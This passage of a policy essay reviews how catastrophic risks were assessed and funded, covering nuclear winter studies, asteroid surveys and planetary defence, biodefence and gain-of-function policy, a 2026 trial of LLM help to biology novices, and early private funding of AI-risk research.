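Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence authorisation act for 2021. The National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* on 25 June 2025, some forty years after the Academy's first report on nuclear winter. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, paid for the study. Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress had limited it to effects other than fallout.

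The committee found major gaps in the data at every stage, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs to trace why their answers differ. It also wanted researchers to examine a range of possible wars instead of concentrating on extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Comparing models would help explain the dispute between Rutgers and Los Alamos, but it cannot show which model is right without better measurements of fires.

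The National Academies called the size of their list of recommendations "daunting" and acknowledged that it was uncertain which were most pressing. This makes the report less useful to a funder with a small budget. The dispute over regional war suggests starting with the fuel in a few representative cities. Scouras and colleagues propose surveys that would use satellite images and software to classify buildings and vegetation.

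In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution from Ireland and New Zealand to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first study of this kind since 1988. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, 144 states voted in favour. China voted for the resolution, the United States abstained, and France, Russia and Britain voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel may consider fallout as well as climate, food, public health and the economy.

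The panel's 21 members have divided into seven working groups and plan to finish their report by autumn 2027. They held a consultation in New York on 30 April 2026, during a conference on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and atomic bomb survivor from Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Even the famine estimates of 2022 do not predict human extinction. Announcing such a strong conclusion before finishing the review gives governments that opposed the panel a reason to doubt its independence.

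## 1992 to today: the search for dangerous asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre or two wide could cool the climate if it hit Earth, much as burning cities might, by filling the stratosphere with dust. Astronomers can measure this danger before a disaster happens, because they can find asteroids one at a time and calculate where each will be for the next hundred years. Since 1992 they have built a list of dangerous asteroids, and they have a fair idea of how many are missing from it.

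### From a workshop to a target

Congress asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids faster, and in January 1992 the agency responded with *The Spaceguard Survey*, the report of an international workshop. The report estimated that an object would have to be 1 to 2 kilometres wide to cause a global catastrophe, striking with the energy of about a million megatons of TNT. At the 1992 rate of discovery, finding nearly all of even the larger objects would have taken more than a century. The workshop proposed six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Within two decades, they would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids wider than a kilometre.

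Nobody built the six telescopes. Instead, in 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years, and paid for searches that mostly used existing telescopes. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. The start of the ten years was unclear enough that astronomers later compared notes on it in emails that SpaceRef published. One of them counted from 21 May 1998, when a NASA official, Carl Pilcher, testified to Congress.

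By 2003 NASA was spending only about $3.5 million a year on the search, and astronomers had found about 60% of the large asteroids, according to Universe Today's *NASA Proposes to Search for Smaller Asteroids*. In 2011 a team using a NASA infrared telescope estimated that there were about 980 of these large asteroids. Astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93%, so NASA had met its goal, though probably a little late.

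### Counting what nobody has seen

A percentage needs a total, and nobody has seen the missing asteroids. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), by twelve scientists under Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes several ways to estimate it. The simplest uses the asteroids that a survey finds again:

share already known = known objects seen again ÷ (known objects seen again + new objects)

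Suppose a survey spots 100 large asteroids in a year and 60 of them are already on the list of known ones. The list is then about 60% complete. If it has 660 entries, there are about 1,100 large asteroids in total.

This works only if known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to see. Suppose another 200 are in orbits where telescopes almost never detect them. The survey would still detect 60 known objects for every 40 new ones, but the true share of known asteroids would be 660 out of 1,300, or 51%. To correct for this, astronomers simulate a survey, including bad weather and moonlight, and calculate what fraction of each kind of asteroid it should detect. They can also estimate the population from craters on the Moon. Stokes's team thought that any remaining error would probably make the total too low.

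Size is uncertain too. An ordinary telescope measures reflected sunlight, so a large dark asteroid can look like a small bright one. Partly for this reason, the team estimated the number wider than a kilometre at 1,090, plus or minus 180.

### How a list lowers the risk

Stokes's team estimated that an object wider than a kilometre hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Without a list, the chance of a strike in the next century is

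100 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 5,000

Now suppose astronomers have found 95% of these objects and calculated that none of them will hit the Earth in that century. Only the other 5% can still do so:

5% × 1 in 500,000 per year = 1 in 10 million per year

The estimated chance of an impact during the century falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000, although the asteroids' orbits have not changed. The chance that any particular asteroid would hit was always either close to zero or close to certain. The earlier figure was an average, reflecting that astronomers did not yet know which was true of each asteroid.

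Surveys find the biggest asteroids first, so the expected harm falls faster than the number of asteroids left to find. But the calculation covers only asteroids. Comets from the outer solar system arrive with months of warning at most, so astronomers cannot rule them out by listing them in advance. In one estimate the team used, a comet strikes about once in 43 million years, which is about 1% of the original danger from large asteroids. Once astronomers have ruled out 95% of the asteroids, comets make up almost a fifth of the remaining danger.

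The search could also have found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The assessed risk would then have risen sharply, and the list would have been useful only if somebody could evacuate the people in the asteroid's path or deflect it, and by 2003 nobody had ever deflected an asteroid.

### The 2003 cost-benefit study

Once most of the large asteroids had been catalogued, NASA asked Stokes's team whether to look for smaller ones. The team estimated that the objects still undiscovered in 2008 would cause an average of about 300 casualties a year. That average combines many centuries with no casualties and a very rare one with a huge number. Finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres would lower the average to fewer than 30 a year.

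The team valued a life at $1.6 million, by scaling an American figure of about $7 million down to the average world income. So preventing 270 casualties a year would be worth

270 × $1.6 million = $432 million a year

It found several search systems that could do this within 20 years for $236 million to $397 million in total. On these figures, the search would repay its cost about a year after it was finished. The full calculation also included property damage, counted the benefit of warnings that allowed people to evacuate, and discounted benefits in the distant future. In the central case, every system the team considered paid for itself in its first year of operation.

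These ratios need care, because the systems were alternatives. LINEAR, a survey that was already running, had the best ratio of all, but it could not have reached the 140-metre goal. A funder should ask what each extra dollar buys, which follows from the team's costs and returns:

| System | Cost, including ten years of operation | Return per extra dollar over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
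| LINEAR | $12.5 million | $181 | $891 |
| 4-metre telescope in Hawaii | $94 million | $23 | $302 |
| 2-metre telescope in low Earth orbit | $268.5 million | $2.40 | $52 |

Returns fall steeply as the systems become more ambitious, but they are much higher when counted over a century, because a list of asteroids keeps most of its value after the telescope is switched off.

The estimate of harm is the weakest part. More than half of the 300 casualties stand in for property damage from tsunamis, so the figure is not a forecast of deaths. The team also assumed that someone could "presumably" deflect an asteroid found on a collision course. NASA called the findings preliminary. Even if the team overstated the harm tenfold, the cheaper systems would still have been worth buying.

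### The 2005 law and the missed deadline

In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. Stokes's team had asked for a goal stated as a share of the risk, but Congress chose a share of the objects, which is easier to check but counts a 150-metre asteroid the same as a 900-metre one.

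Congress did not provide the money to meet the target. In 2007 NASA replied that it could not afford a new programme, and in 2010 a National Academies committee found that the administration had requested no new funds for the purpose and Congress had appropriated none. Spending on near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The planetary defence budget reached about $150 million in 2019, but much of that was for a deflection test.

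The remaining asteroids were also harder to find. NASA says some are as dark as charcoal and many stay close to the Sun in the sky, where ground-based telescopes cannot see them. A space telescope would help, but the one NASA chose, NEO Surveyor, took almost two decades to get close to launch. In 2022 the administration greatly reduced its funding request for the telescope. A House committee voted to add $55 million, according to the National Space Society, an advocacy group, but by then the launch had been delayed from 2026.

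When the deadline passed, astronomers had found well under half of the objects. Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty* reported that about 14,000 were still missing in May 2025. NASA puts the total at about 25,000, so astronomers had found about 44% by then. News reports often give a larger figure. *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026) reported that astronomers had catalogued their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid, but that count includes asteroids of every size, and most of them do not come close enough to the Earth's orbit to be a threat.

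### Moving an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, as HuffPost Greece's *Η απειλή των αστεροειδών και η πλανητική άμυνα* recounts. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide, close to the size in the 2005 law. Because it orbits another asteroid, telescopes on the ground could measure even a slight change in its motion. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The impact shortened that by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

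DART supported the assumption that Stokes's team had made without evidence, but it also showed why dangerous asteroids have to be found long before they would hit. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. At that speed, an object would take about 75 years to drift off course by the radius of the Earth. Orbital motion usually magnifies the shift, and a heavier spacecraft would push harder, but a deflection still needs years or decades of notice. One test also cannot show how asteroids made of different material would respond. A European probe, Hera, is due to examine Dimorphos and measure how effectively the impact pushed it.

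### 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. It was roughly 60 metres wide, too small for the 2005 law to cover but large enough to devastate a city. In January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, the level at which an international network of observatories notifies the United Nations. Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that this was the first time anyone had used the procedure.

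NASA published each new estimate. The probability climbed to about 3% in mid-February and was close to zero a week later. Such estimates normally behave this way, though the result can look like a false alarm. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line has shortened so much that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

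NASA did not wait for the final answer, although waiting would have avoided some alarming headlines. Astronomers share their observations, and the European Space Agency was making its own calculations, so a delay would have looked like concealment. That would have damaged trust in NASA, as secrecy about fallout had damaged trust in the Atomic Energy Commission.

### NEO Surveyor in late 2026

NEO Surveyor is an infrared telescope with a 50-centimetre mirror. It will detect the heat of asteroids instead of reflected sunlight, so dark ones will be much easier to see. Astronomers can work out an asteroid's temperature by measuring its heat in two infrared bands, and then estimate its size. The telescope will operate about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun, and its sunshade will let it search parts of the sky that telescopes on the ground miss.

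The sunshade, which is 6 metres tall and also carries the solar panels, reached the assembly site in Colorado ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*. NASA (2026) announced on 26 October that it was ready. The agency plans to launch NEO Surveyor no earlier than September 2027 and has committed to launching it by June 2028.

The mission costs $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review. In 2003 Stokes's team priced a space telescope of the same width, in a similarly distant position, at about $250 million. The mission costs about three times that much after inflation, but it would still repay its cost within a few years if the team's estimate of the harm is right.

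According to Canal 26's *Detecta posibles choques con 100 años de anticipación* (2026), the telescope is meant to find at least two-thirds of the missing objects wider than 140 metres in its first five years. If 14,000 are missing, finding two-thirds would leave about 4,700 and raise the share found to about 81%. NASA would therefore need a longer mission, or help from large new telescopes on the ground, to reach 90%, and would do so well over a decade late.

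Funding for the search looks fairly safe, though not certain. The administration's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 each proposed cutting NASA's science funding by nearly half (Koeppel 2026, *NASA is betting on cheaper missions as a way to sustain science*). But both parties supported planetary defence at a House hearing in May 2025 (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*).

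### Paying for what is easy to count

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. He put the chance at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. The last two are personal judgements that many people dispute, but even much lower estimates would far exceed the figure for asteroids. Asteroids may have got a law, a percentage target and a space telescope because astronomers could count them.

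Protection from asteroids is also popular. Amy Mainzer, who leads NEO Surveyor and so has an interest in the matter, told Congress that Americans in large polls placed it among NASA's top two priorities. Popularity is a reason for a democracy to spend money on something, but it is weak evidence of where the money would do the most good.

A better defence is that the size of a danger matters less to a funder than how much of it the money can remove. Suppose two disasters would be equally bad and research on each costs the same. A large asteroid has a 1 in 5,000 chance of striking this century, and a survey followed by deflection would remove 95% of that, or 0.019 percentage points. The other disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and research has a 1 in 100 chance of halving it. The expected reduction is

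1% × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.005 percentage points

The asteroid survey does almost four times as much good, although the other disaster is 50 times as likely. But if the research has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the reduction in risk is 0.05 percentage points, and the research does more good than the survey. The choice therefore depends on the odds that the research will succeed. Nobody can measure those odds, and a funder who favours whatever can be measured will tend to treat them as zero.

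The case for the search that NASA began in 1998 is very strong. It cost a few million dollars a year, dealt with a global danger and had a clear end. The case for the 140-metre search is weaker, because it costs far more and most of the objects it will find could devastate a region but not the world. They would hardly count under Dewey's definition, though a government still has good reason to look for them. Cancelling NEO Surveyor would not automatically free $1.2 billion for work on pandemics or AI, since NASA would probably spend the money on other space missions. A foundation that can fund any of these fields does not face that constraint and should compare them directly.

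## 2001 to today: biodefence, virus discovery and risky pathogen research

Dewey's first example of a crucial phenomenon was how vulnerable humanity is to accidents from biological engineering. When he wrote about it in 2014, the United States had spent more than a decade and many billions of dollars on research into dangerous pathogens. Most of the money went to vaccines, drugs and the study of particular microbes, and very little went to finding out how often laboratories have accidents or how bad one could be.

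### After the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded by greatly increasing research money for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a branch of NIH.

| NIAID | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
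| Rest of the budget | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefence project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 (estimate) |
| Other project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 (estimate) |

Biodefence grew from under 2% of NIAID's budget to almost 39% in five years. The figures come from the institute's *Questions and Answers Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to more than 750 microbiologists who had complained in *Science* that March.

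By the microbiologists' count, grants that mentioned the government's priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 between 2001 and January 2005, while grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefence fell by 41%. In their letter they called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005). All the signatories had served on two groups of NIH review panels or received grants through them, so they knew the field well and also competed for its money. Seventy-seven scientists on NIH's staff then made similar criticisms, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

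NIAID answered that the biodefence money was new, and that the Department of Defense or Homeland Security would have received the extra $1.5 billion a year if NIH had not. NIAID also objected to the count, which covered only four of the up to 30 review panels that handled such grants and compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months. The unequal periods explain little of the fall, which would still have been about 32% if grants had continued at the same rate for the missing eight months. The objection about the panels is stronger, because some of the lost grants may have moved to panels that were not counted.

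Both sides may have been right. NIAID's totals covered all infectious diseases and immunology, while the letter was about a small part of microbiology. New money also can't produce trained microbiologists quickly. In 2004 about 26% of biodefence applications to NIAID succeeded, compared with about 24% of others, so biodefence applications had little advantage once submitted. But more than a quarter of successful applications were now for biodefence. Scientists had moved towards the available funding, as NIAID acknowledged and welcomed.

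The programme's stated goal, a sensible one, was to develop medical countermeasures against bioterrorism. Pursuing it meant that more people in more laboratories handled dangerous microbes, and nobody set aside a comparable budget to measure the resulting risk. The anthrax case suggested that the risk was real. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died in 2008, before any trial.

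### Looking for the next pandemic in animals

In 2009 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, began PREDICT, a programme to find dangerous viruses before they reached people. It tested bats, rodents, monkeys and people in about 30 countries. Over ten years it cost about $200 million, collected more than 140,000 samples and found roughly 1,000 new viruses. One of these, found in bats in Sierra Leone, is a relative of Ebola, but nobody knows whether it makes people ill.

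In 2018 Dennis Carroll, the USAID official who had designed PREDICT, and his colleagues proposed a far larger effort, the Global Virome Project. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses from the families most likely to cause human disease, and that 630,000 to 830,000 of these could infect people. The project would find about 70% of the 1.7 million in ten years for $1.2 billion. Finding all of them would cost about $7 billion, because the last viruses are the rarest.

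The proposal assumed a cost of about $1,000 per virus, whereas PREDICT had spent about $200,000 for each one. Promising a two-hundredfold saving was ambitious, even though PREDICT's spending also covered training thousands of people and equipping laboratories, and genetic sequencing was getting cheaper every year.

Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), who study how viruses evolve, objected in *Pandemics* more to the purpose of broad virus surveys than to their price. According to KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they accepted that the surveys would teach biologists a lot about viral diversity, but expected them to be of little practical use in stopping outbreaks. Ebola had just returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and although scientists had known the virus for four decades, they still could not say where or when it would appear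 next. Holmes and colleagues wanted the money spent on monitoring people instead, especially those who live or work close to animals, so that doctors would catch a new infection early.

Prediction from a list is hard because even a very accurate test gives mostly false warnings when dangerous viruses are rare. Suppose that 700,000 animal viruses could infect people, but only 70 could cause a pandemic. Suppose also that scientists had a test, far better than any that exists, that identified all 70 and was wrong about only 1% of the others. It would flag the 70 along with about 7,000 others, so 99% of its warnings would be false.

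Covid provided some evidence for each side. PREDICT had spent years collecting coronaviruses from Asian bats, but it gave no warning of the one that began to spread in 2019, as the programme's money was running out. However, in January 2020 a Bangkok laboratory that had trained with PREDICT identified the first known case outside China. This is a good argument for training laboratories, but it does little to support cataloguing viruses, because the laboratory was testing a sick traveller, the kind of surveillance Holmes and his colleagues had recommended.

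### Whether the list itself is a danger

In 2021 USAID announced a successor called DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme led by Washington State University. It was expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses and then study which were most likely to infect people.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that success would be worse than failure. A would-be terrorist cannot tell which of the many viruses in nature could cause a pandemic, and a public ranking would supply that information. Defenders would gain less from it, because they cannot test whether a vaccine protects people from a virus that nobody has yet caught. They would also have to prepare for every virus near the top of the list, since an attacker could use any one of them.

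Supporters of virus discovery reply that natural pandemics are certain to recur, while a deliberate one has never happened. That is a reasonable point, but it does not settle the matter. Suppose a natural pandemic as bad as Covid has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and the list would prevent one in a hundred of them. The benefit is then

2% × 1/100 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 per year

Publishing the list would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of an equally bad deliberate release by more than 1 in 5,000. Nobody can estimate either number well. But surveillance of people brings much of the benefit without adding to what an attacker knows, so a funder can prefer it without knowing the exact numbers.

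USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, about two years into the five-year programme, after officials and outside scientists questioned whether its benefits justified the risks. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, which also ended much of the US funding to monitor for human disease outbreaks abroad.

### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

The same problem arises when scientists alter a pathogen to learn what it might become. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that modified bird flu viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for the work, which answered a question of the kind Dewey had in mind, since bird flu kills many of the people it infects but hardly ever passes between them. The experiments also created the hazard they were meant to study. The scientists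 who tested tumour viruses in mice in the 1970s had avoided this by choosing a virus that does not harm people.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, first asked the journals to leave out key details. It changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. That year Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, repeated his view that the benefits outweighed the risks. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against such experiments, points out that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis when officials began making this claim.

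Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities became known as gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to NSABB (2016).

Over the next few months, scientists published estimates of the danger that differed by a factor of at least 3 million. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins calculated that a laboratory working on such flu viruses had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in any year. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission had refused to believe similarly small probabilities that a contractor produced for reactors.

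### What Gryphon could not measure

NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. It also paid for a separate ethical analysis (NSABB). *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study with parts on accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The firm calculated how much the risk changed when the work used modified viruses instead of natural ones.

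NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, meaning the actual chance of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that Gryphon could not supply it because human error dominated the risk and there was almost no data on such error. For example, the firm estimated that staff were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan failure alarm than the fan was to fail. But it had to borrow most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. It found only one source with measurements from biological workplaces, a study of how often animals bite veterinary technicians in Minnesota.

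Records of real accidents were no better. The United States had no complete system for reporting them and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and the Beijing outbreak spread to nine people and killed one. But nobody can calculate an accident rate from a few well-known cases without also knowing how many people were doing such work and how many accidents went unreported.

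Funders need to know an experiment's absolute risk, not only its relative risk. Suppose an experiment is ten times more likely to cause a pandemic than ordinary work on the same virus. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 10 billion a year, the experiment's risk is 1 in 1 billion, which is still very safe. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000, the experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year, which almost nobody would accept. The study therefore did little to resolve the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the missing numbers distracted from the policy questions.

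Critics also had little time to check the work. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he examined only one chapter.

Ritterson and Casagrande proposed filling the gap with $5 million a year for biosafety research and tracking, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget. Their company, Gryphon, might have won some of that money, but their comparison with aviation is persuasive. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached other companies. The government then set up a system that lets crews report mistakes without blame. Accident rates have since fallen by about two-thirds, though better aircraft and training must account for some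 of that.

NSABB recommended a similar database for laboratories that would include near misses, but the White House left it out of its guidance in January 2017. NIH returned to the idea in August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting. Laboratories would have to report every incident at the two highest levels of containment, including possible exposures (NIH, 2026). The rules would cover only institutions that NIH supports, and would not by themselves fund research on the reports.

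### From review to prohibition

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing experiments likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. A department panel would review each project before NIH funded it. The panel saw a handful of projects in its first few years and did not publish its members' names. Critics suspected that risky work was going ahead without review but had no way to check.

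Covid made the argument much fiercer, because some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. Others think it came from animals on sale in the city. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that covered more pathogens and gave universities more responsibility for spotting dangerous projects. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before. The order also stopped federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research.

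The order set a 120-day deadline for new rules. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without any. The rules came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. In the meantime, the government had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a report on the policy republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is odd that it accounted for so many of the projects suspended as potentially catastrophic.

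The 2026 policy restricts research by its possible consequences rather than by a list of pathogens. It bans federal money for any work on a biological agent that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists these outcomes, which include making an agent spread more easily, weakening the protection that vaccines give, and bringing back an extinct agent. Work that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may still get money after the university has weighed its risks and benefits and a new independent board has reviewed it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).

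Under the policy, a "substantial risk" means a ban, while something that "could potentially" happen means a review. Estimates of the risk have differed by a factor of millions, so two honest reviewers could easily put the same project in different categories. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy might turn out both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the broad wording because no list can cover everything that biologists will try.

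The independent board is better than letting NIH judge projects it wants to fund. But scientists and their universities still decide first whether a project needs outside review, and they have an interest in deciding that it doesn't. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded work. According to the policy itself, stopping that work would take a new law, as Jones Day (2026) noted in November.

Agencies had until 26 October to set up the board and until 25 November to publish detailed rules. The suspended projects will stay suspended until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government has banned the most dangerous experiments without obtaining the accident rates that Gryphon asked for. That can be the right choice when an accident could kill millions and the benefits look small. But the new board will have to weigh the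 risks of experiments that aren't banned with much the same poor data as before.

### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

The policy also sets up a group of officials to watch how AI affects biology, including research done only on computers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). One fear is that chatbots could give an untrained person skills that used to take years to learn in a laboratory. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but these tests don't measure the ability to handle living cells.

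Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could make anything dangerous. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

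The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). AI did not help on this measure, but the result is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success with AI to a more than twofold increase.

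The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The tasks proved much harder, and at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the same kind of calculation, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

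Other results hint at a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), although the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

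Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large AI companies, funded the study by Hong and colleagues. Those companies have an interest in a finding that their products do not help people make viruses. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, and staff of several AI companies helped design the study. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before they began and their analysis before they knew which group was which, and they have published their code. These protections are much better than those in the fallout or reactor studies, and there is no sign that the sponsors influenced the result.

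The trial provides little evidence about newer models. The researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do, or of what AI could do when combined with other tools, such as those that automate laboratory work. If the participants failed because they lacked manual skill, better chatbots might not help much. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can correct such errors, so a more accurate model might produce a different result.

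The last session took place in August 2025, and the companies had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. A funder who wants to know whether the danger is growing would have to pay for the same test every year or so, with several times as many participants.

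## 2014 to today: foundations pay for research on AI risk

In 2014, Dewey argued that governments should pay for research on how fast AI would improve and how badly it could go wrong. Hardly any did at the time, so private donors paid instead. They began with about $7 million in 2015, and by 2026 a single funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in a year. Dewey helped that funder choose its grants for a time.

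### Why private donors came first

Governments had paid for fallout research because they were already exploding bombs, and for ozone research because they had to decide about aircraft and spray cans. In 2014 few officials had any comparable decision to make about AI. Even people who took the danger seriously thought it was distant. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey, said the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. It also said early work might be redundant, because others would do the most important research once the danger was closer and easier to understand.

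Research agencies also had nobody to judge the proposals, which they normally send to established specialists. Few groups worked on the subject, and two of them, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. AI researchers had little professional reason to study the risks, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, observed in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that such groups overlapped little with mainstream AI research. He knew of interested government funders, but they seemed to him to "operate under heavy constraints".

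Europe provided an early exception in August 2015, when the European Research Council awarded €2 million to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The council funds individual researchers in any subject, so Bostrom did not need an established field of AI safety to win the grant. His project was about how to make decisions when a danger is speculative but potentially catastrophic. The abstract published by the Future of Humanity Institute lists three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and machine intelligence. In the first two, the research needed to settle whether a danger is real can itself be dangerous. The grant brought public money to the subject in the same summer as the first large private grants, but it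 paid for philosophy and decision theory rather than research on how to control AI.

### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer organisation in Boston, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a grant programme.

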